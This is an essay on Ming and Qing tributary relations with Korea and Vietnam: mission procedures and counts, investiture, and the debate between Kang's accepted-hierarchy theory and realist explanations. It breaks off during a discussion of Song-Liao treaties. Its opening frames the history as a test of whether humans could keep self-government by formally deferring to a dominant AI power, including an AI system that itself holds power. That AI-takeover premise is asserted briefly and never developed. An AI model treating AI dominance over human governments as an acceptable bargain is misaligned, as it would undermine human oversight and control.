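# Formal submission and practical self-rule in the Chinese tributary order, and whether humans could strike the same bargain with AI powers

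## How tributary relations worked

From 1368 until the late nineteenth century, the rulers of Korea and Vietnam acknowledged the emperor of China as their superior. They sent him embassies with gifts and letters of submission, dated those letters by his reign, and took their royal titles from him. At home they mostly governed as they pleased. Historians call such a ruler or state a tributary, and the superior, who claims supremacy without governing the tributary directly, a suzerain.

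Scholars disagree about why the arrangement lasted so long. Some think that both sides accepted the ranking and the duties that came with it. Others explain it by military force and money, since conquering Korea or Vietnam would have cost China more than either was worth. Still others credit the weaker courts, which learned to use formal submission to their advantage. The disagreement bears on whether humans could keep control of their own governments and laws by formally deferring to an AI power (either a state made dominant by its AI or an AI system that itself holds dominant power). A weaker state is much safer if its stronger neighbour holds back out of respect for the rules than if it holds back because invasion is currently too expensive.

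### The parties

The Ming dynasty ruled China from 1368 to 1644, and the Qing, whose emperors were Manchus from the north-east, ruled from 1644 to 1912. The Choson dynasty ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910. Control of Vietnam, which Chinese officials called Annam, changed far more often.

Vietnam broke away from Chinese rule in the tenth century, as the Tang dynasty collapsed. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a warlord named Dinh Bo Linh sent envoys to the new Song court in 973 and 975 and quickly received investiture. Investiture was the emperor's formal recognition of a foreign ruler as the lawful king of his country.

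| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 973–975 | The ruler of newly independent Vietnam sends envoys to China and receives investiture |
| 1368 | The Ming dynasty takes power in China |
| 1392 | The Choson dynasty takes power in Korea |
| 1407–1427 | The Ming occupy Vietnam and govern it directly, until Le Loi drives them out and founds the Later Le dynasty |
| 1431 | The Ming recognise Le Loi as king |
| 1540 | The Mac, who have seized the throne from the Le, submit to the Ming |
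| 1637 | Choson submits to the Manchus |
| 1644 | The Qing replace the Ming in China |
| 1788–1789 | Qing troops enter Vietnam to rescue the last Le king, and the rebel leader Nguyen Hue defeats them |
| 1802 | The Nguyen dynasty takes power in Vietnam |
| 1885 | After a war with France, the Qing accept French control of Vietnam |
| 1895 | After a war with Japan, the Qing recognise Korea as fully independent |

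Other rulers sent tribute, including the kings of Siam and Ryukyu, the island chain that is now Okinawa. But Korea and Vietnam shared a land border with China, so a Chinese army could reach them.

### A tribute mission, step by step

The best guide to the procedure is the *Collected Statutes*, the Qing government's administrative handbook. *On The Ch'ing Tributary System* (Fairbank and Têng, 1941) translates long passages of it into English. The Qing took over the Ming rules and changed them gradually, so the outline holds for both dynasties.

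The statutes set how often each country could send a mission and which route it had to take. Koreans came every year, overland through the Manchurian city of Mukden. Vietnamese envoys came every few years and crossed into the southern province of Guangxi. At the frontier, the provincial governor checked that the letter and gifts were genuine before reporting to the throne. Benedict de Goez, who travelled across Central Asia in 1604, described merchants who forged letters from their kings and went to the Chinese court as ambassadors, because tribute got them into the Chinese market.

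Most members of a Vietnamese mission went no further than the border. The 1764 edition of the Qing statutes let Vietnam send at most a hundred men. Twenty could go on to Beijing, while officials fed the others from the government granary. Kang and colleagues describe Vietnamese missions with hundreds of scholar-officials and staff, which is hard to reconcile with that limit, at least under the Qing. Korean missions had no fixed limit on unpaid retainers.

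The envoys travelled from the frontier at Chinese expense, with horses, boats, food and a military escort. In Beijing they lodged in the Residence for Tributary Envoys, where officials of the Board of Ceremonies, the ministry in charge of ritual, inspected the gifts and distributed them, sending elephants to one palace department, horses to another and daggers to the armoury. The gifts had to be products of the sender's own country, and the letter of submission came with them.

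The envoys rehearsed the ceremony before the audience. On the day, they stood in the palace courtyard in their own country's court dress, on the west side, in the last place. At an usher's command they knelt three times and touched their heads to the ground nine times. This was the full kotow (or kowtow), to which European diplomats later objected strongly. The emperor then let them sit and gave them tea. Fairbank and Têng point out that the highest Chinese officials also performed the kotow to the emperor, and that the emperor himself knelt and bowed to Heaven. The gesture expressed an inferiority that the envoys shared with everyone else in the empire.

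Banquets and return gifts followed. According to the hobbyist wiki Samurai Archives, Korean envoys kept some of the gifts and took most of them home to their king. Officials then opened a market at the Residence for three to five days, though Koreans and Ryukyuans could trade for longer. Goods that arrived with a mission passed through customs duty-free. Chinese merchants could not sell the visitors weapons, saltpetre or works of history. Vietnamese envoys typically spent about six months in Beijing, much of it in meetings and gathering news. On the way home, an usher accompanied them to make sure they did not loiter. If an envoy died in the capital, the court supplied a coffin and red satin and sent an official to conduct the sacrifices.

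The historian T. F. Tsiang, whom Fairbank and Têng quote, thought that the Chinese court made no profit from tributary relations, since its gifts were usually worth more than the tribute. Samurai Archives, a wiki whose figures deserve some caution, puts the court's total spending on a single Korean embassy at around 80,000 taels of silver. Fairbank and Têng found it too simple to conclude that China bought its neighbours' submission, because this contradicts what Chinese officials believed they were doing and ignores the possibility that the court had commercial interests of its own, such as exporting silk. The senders did not always gain either, for tribute was at times a heavy burden on Korea.

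### How often the missions went

Korea and Vietnam did this at completely different rates.

| Direction | Period | Missions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam to China | 1368–1644 | 74 | one every 3.7 years |
| Vietnam to China | 1644–1839 | 42 | one every 4.6 years |
| Korea to China | 1392–1644 | 1,072 | a little over four a year |
| China to Korea | 1392–1644 | 186 | about three every four years |

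The Vietnamese figures come from Kang and colleagues. The Korean total comes from Nguyen Thi Thu Thuy's *Joseon Dynasty Missions to the Ming Dynasty from 1392 to 1644* (2023), and the count of Ming missions to Korea comes from a later article by the same historian (Nguyen 2026). Nguyen gives the Korean average as 4.7 missions a year, but 1,072 missions over 252 years is about 4.3 a year.

On these numbers, Korean envoys set out for the Ming court roughly sixteen times as often as Vietnamese ones. The true gap may be smaller, since Nguyen appears to count missions of every kind and Kang and colleagues count only tributary ones. The Vietnamese total for the Qing period is also probably a little low, because it comes partly from a table that Fairbank and Têng compiled from annals they knew to be incomplete. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. Choson sent three regular embassies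 a year to the Ming, for the New Year, the emperor's birthday and the birthdays of the imperial princes, and added special ones whenever it had something to ask or report.

Averages also obscure periods when missions were rare. Vietnam sent only one in the reign of the Ming emperor Yongle (1403–1424), who spent most of that time trying to rule Vietnam directly. It sent only four in the forty-five years of the Jiajing reign (1522–1566), when the Le and the Mac were fighting for the throne.

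By the early nineteenth century, some tributaries combined several scheduled tributes into one delivery. The statutes of 1818 required four tributes a year from Korea, but the Koreans delivered them together at the end of the year. Vietnam owed one tribute every two years and sent an envoy with two every four years.

### An investiture, step by step

When a Choson king died while the Ming ruled China, his court reported the death to the emperor and asked him to recognise the crown prince. The emperor then granted a posthumous title to the dead king and the title of king to his son. Ji-Young Lee describes this routine in *Diplomatic ritual as a power resource* and notes that Choson officials often consulted the Ming's own ritual handbooks to be sure of performing it correctly.

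The Qing court sent its own envoys to perform the ceremony of appointment in Korea, Vietnam and Ryukyu. Other kings received their patents of appointment through the messengers they had sent to request them. Even among the three favoured kingdoms, the court marked differences in status by the rank of its envoys. Those sent to Korea held the third rank or higher in the Chinese civil service, while those sent to Vietnam held the fifth or lower. The emperor therefore lent the envoys to Vietnam robes of the first rank to make their mission more impressive, and they gave the robes back when they returned.

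According to the Ming statutes, a king receiving his seal knelt with all his officials while the Chinese envoy read out the emperor's command. The envoy held up the seal in both hands and presented it to the king, who took it while still kneeling and passed it to his attendants. Everyone then prostrated themselves, rose to their knees, and stood. From then on, the king owed the emperor letters and gifts on fixed occasions, and he dated the official documents he sent to the court by the emperor's reign.

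The Chinese calendar itself was a rarer favour, given yearly rather than with the seal. Cha (2011), in *Was Joseon a Model or an Exception*, reports that Choson was the only tributary to receive the next year's calendar from the Ming, in one royal copy and a hundred ordinary ones. When China changed dynasties, the tributaries had to exchange their old patents and seals for new ones. Ryukyu surrendered its Ming patent and seal in 1654 and Vietnam in 1666, and the Qing appointed their kings afresh.

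The Ming emperor did not automatically approve a new Choson king, but a king could govern without his approval. Lee counts sixteen investitures of Choson kings between 1392 and 1644, and the Ming questioned Choson's candidate in four of them. The first Ming emperor also refused the seal and edict to Taejo, the founder of the Choson dynasty, who reigned for six years without them.

Vietnam tested the procedure harder, because its rulers often came to power by overthrowing someone China had recognised. A usurpation in 1400 led to the Ming invasion. The Ming recognised Le Loi after he had defeated their army. They also recognised the Mac, but at a lower rank than the Le had held. In 1789 Nguyen Hue drove out a Qing army and promptly sent apologies and tribute, and the emperor named him king of Annam. The official summary in the statutes of 1818 leaves out the battle and records that the Le lost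 the throne and the country chose a new head, who came to offer his allegiance.

After 1427, Chinese investiture in Vietnam mostly confirmed whoever had won power. The court could still decide how long to make him wait, which title to grant him and how much he had to humble himself.

### What the emperor did not control

All of this was formal deference to a superior, expressed through titles, letters, calendar and ceremony. Whether a tributary ruled itself is a separate question that depends on who actually governed it.

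In ordinary times the Choson king appointed his own ministers and magistrates, collected his own taxes and commanded the army, and his courts judged his subjects under Korean law. Vietnam's rulers had the same powers. They put down their own rebellions, and over several centuries they fought and absorbed Champa, a southern neighbour that also sent tribute to China for some of that time. Kang, in *East Asian International Relations*, describes the bargain as formal hierarchy combined with substantial freedom for the smaller states to run their own affairs.

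The general Qing regulations that Fairbank and Têng translate cover dates, routes, head counts, gifts, smuggling, shipwrecked sailors and the conduct of officials on the border. They contain nothing about taxes, courts or the appointment of officials inside Korea or Vietnam.

That silence is significant because Chinese courts did write such rules for other peoples. The Qing put the Mongols under a separate office, the Court of Colonial Affairs. Its regulations required registers of all Mongol men between 18 and 60, with penalties for false reports. They also required the Mongols to attend assemblies that dealt with judicial matters, fined those who stayed away, and forbade tribes to cross each other's boundaries. The emperor paid the Mongol nobles a salary. The Mongols also performed the kotow and presented tribute, in token amounts (one sheep and one bottle of fermented milk, for some chieftains).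 The same ceremony went with close supervision in one place and very little in another, so we can learn almost nothing about who was in charge from the ceremony alone.

Korea and Vietnam had each experienced harsher forms of submission, which provide a baseline for what the absence of self-rule looked like. After Korea submitted to the Mongol empire in 1259, its overlords demanded hostages, population registers and supplies for their armies, made Korea join two invasions of Japan, and used investiture to replace a sitting king with one they preferred. Ming bureaucrats administered Vietnam from 1407 to 1427.

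Succession was the weak point in the arrangement. A tributary ruler needed the Chinese court's approval to be fully legitimate, which gave the court leverage even if it rarely used it. The court also claimed sole control over official communication. A tributary had to write through the Board of Ceremonies or the responsible governor, and Chinese frontier officials could not correspond with foreign countries on private business.

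In exchange for deference, the tributary got recognition, trade, information and sometimes soldiers. The emperor got public acknowledgement of his supremacy and, if things went well, a border that needed little of his attention. The two sides did not have to agree on what the relationship meant. Vietnam's rulers, for example, called themselves kings when they wrote to Beijing and emperors at home.

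### Was there a "tribute system"?

The Ming and Qing had many rules about tribute. The idea that these rules formed one system, through which China conducted all its foreign relations, comes mainly from a 1941 article by Fairbank and Têng, who called the system "a scheme of things entire". Fairbank developed the idea in later work, especially a 1968 volume on what he called the Chinese world order, and it became the standard account.

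The first problem with Fairbank's account is that it relies heavily on Chinese official sources, whose compilers described practically every foreign visitor as a bearer of tribute. The statutes of 1818 record that England "sent an officer to present tribute" in 1793, but the officer was Lord Macartney, George III's ambassador, and Britain was not a tributary of any state. The same section lists Portugal twice, as two different countries.

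Fairbank himself warned that Chinese records of tribute missions might be misleading, though many who borrowed his model left the warning out. *'Getting Asia right'* (Hui, 2023) quotes him as asking, if Chinese records list Macartney as a tribute envoy, "what are we to think of the preceding millennia of so-called tributary missions?" Fairbank also wrote that the Chinese world order was a unified concept only at the Chinese end, and even there only as an ideal.

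The official lists have the same defect. The Ming statutes of 1587 list well over a hundred tributary places and peoples. Fairbank and Têng call this a misleading guide to who was sending tribute that year, because it includes distant ports that Chinese fleets visited in the early 1400s and that dropped out of contact soon after 1433. Xie Zhaozhi, a Ming writer of the early seventeenth century, thought that only four tributaries took their obligations seriously: Choson, Ryukyu, Vietnam and one group of Mongols.

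Several historians have concluded that the phrase "tributary system" does more harm than good. *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System* (2013) lists John Wills, James Hevia and Laura Hostetler among those who think that Fairbank and his followers generalised too far. Hevia's best-known book studies the Macartney embassy as an encounter shaped by Qing rules for receiving guests. In *The Tenacious Tributary System*, Perdue (2015) criticises more recent writers who treat the system as a sound description of the past and even as a model for Asia's future. Perdue sees a shifting mixture of trade, force, diplomacy and ritual rather than a single order. Mark Mancall, quoted by Song Nianshen, argued that tribute relations were always bilateral, with China's ruler as one partner, so the tributaries belonged to no common body.

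Cha adds that the neighbours who most threatened the Ming stayed outside the arrangement, which makes it harder to credit the arrangement with keeping order across Asia. Cha prefers the looser term "tributary relations", which allows for differences between one pair of courts and another.

*Mapping China* also defends Fairbank in part, arguing that his critics have thrown out a good deal of careful research along with the generalisation. That seems right. Nobody doubts that Choson envoys went to Beijing year after year, or that the Board of Ceremonies had rules for receiving them. The 1941 article was also fairly modest in places. It ventured only one generalisation, that tribute provided a framework in which all sorts of interests found expression. The critics have refuted only the inference from a Chinese rulebook to a shared order that everyone in the region accepted.

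Korea and Vietnam each had a separate relationship with China, with its own history. Cha regards Choson, the usual textbook model of a tributary, as an exception because it observed the rites so fully. Vietnam ranked just behind it in the official Ming history, though it observed the rites much less fully. In 1482 a Ming official pointed out that Vietnam had submitted false reports and asked the emperor to reprimand it, but the emperor punished the official instead.

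## The case that an accepted hierarchy kept the peace

The emperor who punished an official for exposing Vietnam's false reports evidently cared more about smooth relations than about catching Vietnam in a lie. David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks the region's courts usually felt the same way. He thinks they stayed at peace because they agreed on who ranked where and what each owed the others.

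Kang set out the theory in a 2010 book and summarized it in a short piece with the same title, *East Asia Before the West* (Kang 2011). The summary describes two patterns between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan had clear borders and seldom went to war with one another. Along the vast frontier to the north and west, fighting with nomadic peoples never stopped for long. Kang argues that the patterns differed because the four states followed the rules of tribute and the nomads mostly did not.

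The four states were capable of fighting, so a lack of money or organisation can't explain the long peace. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi sent more than 160,000 troops to Korea in about 700 ships, planning to go on and conquer China. According to Kang, in *East Asian International Relations Peaceful and Stable for Centuries*, the Imjin War that followed involved five to ten times as many men and supplies as the Spanish Armada. Choson Korea survived with the help of a large Ming army. Kang counts this as the only war among China, Korea and Japan in more than six centuries.

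That count depends on how one classifies the Manchus, who invaded Korea in 1627 and 1637, before they ruled China. Kang groups them with the nomads. Valerie Hansen, a Yale historian who admired the book, doubts that the two groups were so distinct. Hansen (2011) points out in *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System* that the Manchus adopted tributary practice immediately, and that the Kitan and Jurchen, two earlier northern peoples, had mastered it within a few years. They still fought China, so knowing the rules was not enough to keep the peace. Kang's theory also requires that both sides accepted their places under those rules.

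### What realists would expect

Kang's main opponents are realists, who explain what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them. Most realists think one state can't dominate a region for long. Kang and colleagues turn this view into three predictions about how states would behave without an accepted hierarchy, name each after a well-known realist, and test them against Vietnam's relations with China.

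| Realist | Prediction | Vietnam and China, 1365–1789 |
|---|---|---|
| John Mearsheimer | The strong state tries to conquer the weak one | One attempt at conquest, from 1407 to 1427 |
| Kenneth Waltz | The weak state arms against the strong one | Little fortification or planning for war with China |
| Stephen Walt | Weak states ally against the strong one | No alliance with Champa; both asked China to settle their quarrels |

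Kang and colleagues conclude from these results that a hierarchy must have existed. Without one, they would expect conquest, arming and alliances, but there was very little of any of them.

The inference depends on the predictions, and they are rather crude. The Mearsheimer prediction leaves out how ruinous a war of conquest can be for the attacker. A ruler who leaves his neighbour alone for that reason behaves just like one who respects the rules. Walt is also an odd choice, because he holds that states ally against threats rather than against power as such. If Vietnam didn't find China threatening, for whatever reason, Walt would not expect it to look for allies.

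The missing alliances and fortresses are also weak evidence that Vietnam accepted China's rank. Kang (2013), in *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*, cites a survey of more than two thousand years of world history in which the political scientist William Wohlforth and colleagues found that weak states often fail to combine against a dominant one. Kang fairly uses this finding against the realists, but it also means that Vietnam's failure to combine with other states against China needs no special explanation.

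Kang and colleagues have a better argument, based on the records of the two courts. If China had wanted Vietnam but lacked the strength to take it, they reason, officials would have argued about whether an invasion could work. Instead, they find that after the Ming withdrawal the Chinese court discussed Vietnam as an accepted neighbour with ordinary problems. Kang later read through the official chronicles of the Ming and Qing, and told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China, that the Qing records contain almost no discussion of annexing Vietnam. Officials mostly debated which Vietnamese faction to recognise. This is evidence that conquest was off the agenda, but the reason could have been the memory of a lost war rather than respect.

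### How an agreed ranking could prevent war

Kang and colleagues define a hierarchy as a political contract between a stronger and a weaker party. The contract settles how they divide whatever they might fight over, sets up arrangements for handling future disputes, and delegates some political authority from the subordinate to the superior. This delegation distinguishes a hierarchy from an international organisation. In the Chinese case, the delegated authority was narrow, consisting mainly of the right to recognise kings and sometimes to judge between rivals.

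States fight over status as well as land, and two rulers who each claim to be the other's superior can quarrel over every letter they exchange. Kang hypothesizes that states will have stable relations if they agree on their relative status and strength, even if one is far stronger. He also expects states that disagree about status to be more prone to conflict, whatever the balance of power.

Kang developed this idea with Xinru Ma, a political scientist at Stanford, in their 2024 book *Beyond Power Transitions*. They call the agreement a "common conjecture", meaning East Asian states' shared understanding of who led and how each should behave. They treat the Imjin War as a case where it broke down. Hideyoshi ordered Korea to let his army through to attack China, and the Koreans found the demand so absurd that they refused to believe he would invade. Kang told ChinaTalk that there is almost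 no sign that Hideyoshi compared his strength with China's before he attacked, a comparison realists would expect a challenger to make.

An agreement about rank is useful only if each side can see that the other still accepts it, and tribute missions helped to show this. Whenever Korean envoys knelt in Beijing, they reaffirmed the ranking in front of Chinese officials and other foreigners. The emperor reaffirmed his side by feeding them, rewarding them and sending them home. The envoys also carried news in both directions. A court that stopped sending missions, or changed the wording of its letters, warned of trouble long before anyone raised an army.

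The emperor got recognition without paying for a conquest. Kang's 2013 essay suggests that a large state may give up gains it could extract from a small one in return for deference. *Me, Myself, and My Hegemony*, an article in the 2017 *Harvard Journal of Asiatic Studies* special issue *The Tributary System*, argues that tributary relations gave China little power abroad but a good deal of legitimacy at home. When foreign kings obeyed the emperor, he appeared to his own subjects to have Heaven's approval.

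The weaker king gained safety without arming against China and could use his soldiers elsewhere. In their 2022 book *State Formation through Emulation*, Chin-Hao Huang and Kang go further, describing a Chinese commitment to protect Korea, Japan and Vietnam in exchange for respect. The Ming army in Korea fits this well. Kang and colleagues also cite the political scientist David Cunningham, who argues that rebels are less likely to start a civil war when they expect a dominant state to defend the government. Vietnam's rebels were apparently not deterred, since most of the recorded violence in Vietnam was internal.

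Disputes still arose, but a shared culture made them easier to negotiate. Educated Koreans, Vietnamese and Japanese read and wrote classical Chinese. Korea and Vietnam modelled their civil service examinations on China's, and by the fifteenth century both had organised their central governments around six ministries, as China had. An official in Hanoi or Seoul therefore knew roughly how an official in Beijing thought, which precedents he respected and which office would handle a dispute.

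Kang gives the example of border talks between the Qing and Choson in the early eighteenth century, following an account by the historian Andre Schmid. The Qing never threatened force. The Koreans resisted for some time within the procedures of tribute, but when the Qing envoy produced an imperial decree, their resistance "vanished". The border they settled on slightly favoured Choson and lasted from 1714 until the Qing fell. Kang argues that the Koreans obeyed the decree because they thought the emperor had a right to issue it. He may be right, but the Qing had invaded Korea twice within the previous century. The Koreans already knew what the dynasty could do, so the lack of an explicit threat doesn't show that fear played no part.

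Finally, relations tended to return to the old pattern after a shock. Ma and Kang call the practices that restored it "snap-back mechanisms", a phrase the historian Stefan Messingschlager highlights in a review of their 2024 book. Their best example is the aftermath of the Imjin War. According to Kang, Ming troops controlled the Korean peninsula and could have made it a province. The Koreans wanted them to stay because they feared the Japanese would return. But the Ming army went home within about a year of the war's end, and Choson went on sending tribute as before.

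The fall of the Ming was a harder test of the theory, because China was too weak for several decades to deter neighbours who wanted to attack. Open Letters Review's *Beyond Power Transitions by Xinru Ma & David C. Kang* quotes the book's account that Korea and Japan waited to see who would rule all of China and worried about whether the Manchus had the Mandate of Heaven, the divine approval that made an emperor legitimate. Neither tried to seize territory. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for the theory, since the balance of power shifted without changing how the neighbours behaved. Still, the Manchus had already beaten Korea into submission, and Japan had recently failed on the mainland with enormous losses, so both may have had other reasons for restraint.

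In Korea's case, the pattern also returned because the Manchus forced it to. Hansen notes more generally that tributary relations had no peaceful way to register a change in two countries' relative power. One side had to win a war before the two could draw new borders and start exchanging envoys again. So the theory explains why a settled ranking lasts much better than how a new one is established.

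In USC Dornsife's *Strong China Has Meant Peace in East Asia, Not Conflict*, Kang offers three pieces of evidence that China's neighbours accepted the hierarchy rather than just putting up with it: Korea, Vietnam and Japan adopted Chinese institutions voluntarily, they used tributary forms with one another, and there is no sign that they smirked at the Chinese behind their backs. The second is the most persuasive, because nobody in Beijing was making them do it. The third is less persuasive, because Vietnam's rulers called themselves emperors at home. They seem to have believed in the hierarchy while holding private views about who belonged at the top.

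All this evidence shares a weakness, which Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, raised with Kang. Schneider suggested that the shared understanding could arise only because China was always vastly stronger than its neighbours. Kang agreed, saying that the smaller states were stuck with an enormous neighbour and had to work out how to live with it. His answer is sensible, but it makes the theory very hard to test. Ma and Kang claim that agreement about rank can keep relations stable whatever the distribution of power, but that distribution hardly changed over most of the period they study.

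Japan's rise in the late nineteenth century changed the balance of power, and Japan fought China. Kang responds that Japan had by then adopted Western ideas about what a great power was, and was trying to survive in a world that Western states dominated. So the shared understanding and the balance of power collapsed at about the same time, and either could have caused the war. *Collective Imaginations and International Order*, another article in the 2017 special issue, concludes that Kang's research design cannot show that culture was the main cause of Chinese dominance, and recommends comparing more regions and periods.

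### Korea's place in the emperor's legitimacy

*Beyond Power Transitions* includes a chapter on how Korea stayed independent until 1910, although it was small, close to Beijing and easy to reach by land. Empires rose and fell beside it for centuries without absorbing it.

Ma and Kang argue that Koreans made their country part of how an emperor proved himself. The passage that Open Letters Review quotes links the idea that Korea's submission confirmed an emperor's legitimacy with the idea that a proper empire ought to preserve Korea's political integrity. A new dynasty therefore had a reason to want Korean envoys at court, and only a Korean king could send them. Annexation would have made Korea a province, which could pay taxes but could not offer the submission of a foreign kingdom.

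This argument is much better than a general appeal to shared values because it identifies a selfish reason for the stronger side to hold back. It also depends on Korean effort. The historian Sixiang Wang, whose work Ma and Kang draw on, shows that Korean envoys deliberately taught emperors that a moral ruler would behave as Korea wished.

The argument explains Korea's survival as a country better than it explains Korean self-rule, and the word "independent" can refer to either. An emperor who valued Korean submission had a reason to preserve the kingdom, but he could still interfere in it constantly. Korea kept a king even under the Mongols, who gave it much less room to govern itself than Choson later had.

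Japan annexed Korea in 1910, which fits the theory up to a point. Fifteen years earlier, Japan had defeated China and made the Qing give up their claim to be Korea's suzerain. As the new dominant power, Japan didn't need Korean tribute to prove itself to its own people, because it had other standards of greatness, including colonies.

### Kelly's Confucian peace

Robert Kelly, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion. He had assumed that people who share a culture compete to lead it, as Christians in Europe killed one another over doctrine. After doing the research, Kelly (2010) reported in *Off to China 3 there was a Confucian peace after all* that he had been wrong about the Confucian states. He published the full argument in 2012 as *A 'Confucian Long Peace' in pre-Western East Asia*.

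Kelly thought that a cultural peace needed both a strong norm against war and a sense among the states that they belonged to one society. He then compared four groups of states, each with a shared culture.

| Group of states | Norm against war | Sense of one society | Years with war | Share of years at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greece | No | Yes | 73 of 141 | 48% |
| Western Christendom | Yes | Yes | 92 of 151 | 39% |
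| Modern Arab states | No | Yes | 8 of 55 | 85% |
| Confucian states under the Qing | Yes | Yes | 1 of 195 | 99% |

The Arab figure falls to 73% if one includes Libya's war in Chad. The Confucian states fought one war with one another between 1644 and 1839, and it lasted two months. Meanwhile the Qing exploited their strength against non-Confucian neighbours, as strong states usually do. Kelly infers that Confucian culture restrained the Confucian states from fighting each other but not from fighting outsiders, much as some scholars think democracy does for democracies.

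Kang and Kelly agree that the peace existed and that ideas mattered, but disagree about which ideas. Kelly argues that the Qing spared fellow Confucians because Confucians disapproved of war, especially with one another. Kang argues that peace depended mainly on agreement about rank, which Confucian learning helped the parties reach and discuss. Kang should therefore expect more danger than Kelly when two Confucian states dispute which ranks higher. Kang does not always keep the two explanations separate. His chapter with Ma on the common conjecture, for example, is titled "Culture, Not Structure".

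Kelly's own table is a problem for his argument, because Christendom met both of his conditions and had the worst record of the four. He blames hypocrisy, but that doesn't explain why Confucians lived up to their principles and Christians didn't. One obvious difference is that Europe had several great powers and no agreed leader, while East Asia had a single great power and an agreed leader. This difference fits Kang's account and the realists' equally well.

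Kelly's starting date of 1644 also helps his case, because it leaves out the Ming occupation of Vietnam, Hideyoshi's invasion and both Manchu invasions of Korea. *Pax Sinica or Confucian Peace?* (2021) accepts that there was a peace of nearly five hundred years but finds no causal mechanism that ties it to Confucian culture. Kelly did look for such a mechanism by tracing Chinese practices towards particular neighbours, but a single dynasty's good record with three countries is weak support for a claim about a whole philosophy.

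### Why would the emperor keep his word?

A contract between unequal parties needs something to hold the stronger one to it. Korea and Vietnam had no court that could enforce the emperor's side of the bargain. If he had accepted their tribute for fifty years and then decided to take their land, their past obedience would not have stopped him. They needed a credible commitment, a promise they could rely on because the emperor could not break it or would lose too much by doing so. Theorists who study war as a failure of bargaining generally think that a dominant state finds such promises extremely hard to make.

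Kang and colleagues know this literature but choose not to answer it. They say they are setting aside the question of how a credible commitment to restraint comes about, to study what a hierarchy looks like once it exists. That would be reasonable if they kept to it, but later in the same article they write that the tributary order "contained credible commitments by China not to exploit secondary states" that accepted its authority. Their evidence shows that China rarely broke such a promise after 1427. It doesn't show that China would have suffered consequences for breaking it, which is what would make the promise credible.

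Kang and colleagues attribute the endurance of these contracts to their ability to solve the commitment problem. But if a hierarchy is defined as stable because it has solved that problem, attributing a long peace to a stable hierarchy adds little to the fact that the peace lasted.

Kang's later argument about Korea is a good reply, though he doesn't present it as one. If an emperor's standing at home depended partly on the submission of foreign kings, and everyone had learned that a true emperor preserves loyal kingdoms, then attacking a loyal tributary would damage his claim to rule China. That damage would come from his own officials and subjects, so the weak state wouldn't have to enforce anything. Regular missions make the tributary's loyalty a matter of public record, which leaves the emperor without an excuse to attack.

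In the ChinaTalk interview, Kang also argues that states, like people, don't constantly look for a chance to attack one another. An emperor who doesn't want to annex Korea doesn't need anything to stop him. This may well be true of most emperors most of the time, but the next emperor might want something different, so a neighbour can't safely disarm just because the current one is peaceful. The founder of the Ming put Korea and Vietnam on a list of countries that his descendants should not invade, but his own son invaded Vietnam.

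The case therefore depends mostly on the argument about legitimacy, which is plausible but underproved. The ideal evidence would be an emperor who wanted a loyal tributary's land and could easily have taken it, but didn't because he feared how it would look. The Ming withdrawal from Korea comes closest, but after years of fighting there, the Ming government had plenty of other reasons to bring its army home.

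Even if the reply is right, it applies only to those whom the emperor regarded as proper tributaries. Schneider asked Kang why China had absorbed Yunnan, Tibet and Xinjiang. Kang leaned towards a cultural answer, that the peoples of the steppe did not want what the Chinese wanted. When Schneider pointed out that Yunnan was not steppe, Kang compared China's expansion to the westward growth of the United States and fell back on a general account, close to a realist's, of organised states overrunning less organised ones.

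The promise was conditional for Vietnam and Korea too. It covered only a lawful king who performed his duties, and the emperor decided who was lawful. In 1406 the Ming sent troops into Vietnam to restore the dynasty they had recognised, as a good suzerain was supposed to do. After Vietnamese forces ambushed them, the emperor sent a far larger army, which stayed for twenty years.

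## The case that power and the cost of conquest kept the peace

The Ming army withdrew from Vietnam because it was losing. Realists think failures like this explain the long peace better than respect for rank does.

The political scientist Yuan-kang Wang argues that a country's rank followed from its strength. Victoria Hui, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, argues that each Chinese dynasty learned from failed attacks to leave its neighbours alone.

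### Rank followed strength

Wang is a structural realist. He thinks rulers have to act on relative power, whatever their culture, because no government stands above states. According to a review from Air University, his 2011 book *Harmony and War* argues that Confucian pacifism (the idea that Confucian rulers avoided war on principle) does not explain Chinese security policy.

The Ming and Qing periods are a poor test of whether power or culture produced the hierarchy, because China was both the strongest state in the region and the highest-ranked. In *Explaining the Tribute System* (2016), Wang examines the years 960 to 1234, when China had rivals as strong as itself or stronger. If Chinese culture produced the hierarchy, the Song dynasty, which then ruled China, should have insisted on its superiority even to these rivals, but it didn't.

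At first, the Song's main rival was the Liao, the Kitan state to the north-east. In late 1004 the Liao emperor and his mother invaded with a reported 200,000 troops. Lau (1992), in *A Strategic Analysis of the 1005 Sung-Liao War*, explains that both sides soon wanted to stop because neither was sure of winning. An unusually cold winter had frozen the swamps and waterways that the Song relied on to slow the Kitan cavalry. The Song emperor went to the front at Shanyuan, a small city with barely enough supplies, where his men had finished the defences the day before the Kitans arrived. But the Kitans lost their commander, and the Song troops fought better than expected.

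The Liao dowager asked for land that an earlier Chinese state had ceded to the Kitans and another had taken back. The Song envoy refused to discuss land but hinted that the Song might offer silver and silk. The oath that followed (translated by Tsao in *Texts on Song-Liao Political Relations*) committed the Song to pay 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver every year. It described the payment as help with the Liao's military expenses. Song finance officials would hand it over at a border town, so no ambassador had to carry it to the Liao court as tribute. Both sides promised to keep their troops at home, refuse shelter to fugitives and build no new fortifications.

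Each ruler recognised the other as an emperor. According to Tsao, this was the first time in Chinese history that two Sons of Heaven had done so. They addressed each other as brothers, with the Song emperor as the elder because he was four years older. The official histories of the two dynasties disagree about who asked for peace, and each attributes the request to the other side.

The settlement lasted until 1125, when the Song broke it by inviting the Jurchen, another northern people, to attack the Liao. The Jurchen, who had founded the Jin dynasty, destroyed the Liao and then took northern China from the Song, whose court fled south. Under a treaty of 1141–1142, the Song emperor called himself the Jin emperor's subject, and Jin envoys came to invest him, much as Ming envoys would later invest Korean kings. The Song recovered some standing in 1165, after a Jin invasion and a Song counter-attack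 both failed.

| Settlement | Military position | How the Song emperor ranked | Yearly Song payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Liao, 1005 | Neither side confident of winning | Elder brother | 200,000 bolts of silk, 100,000 taels of silver |
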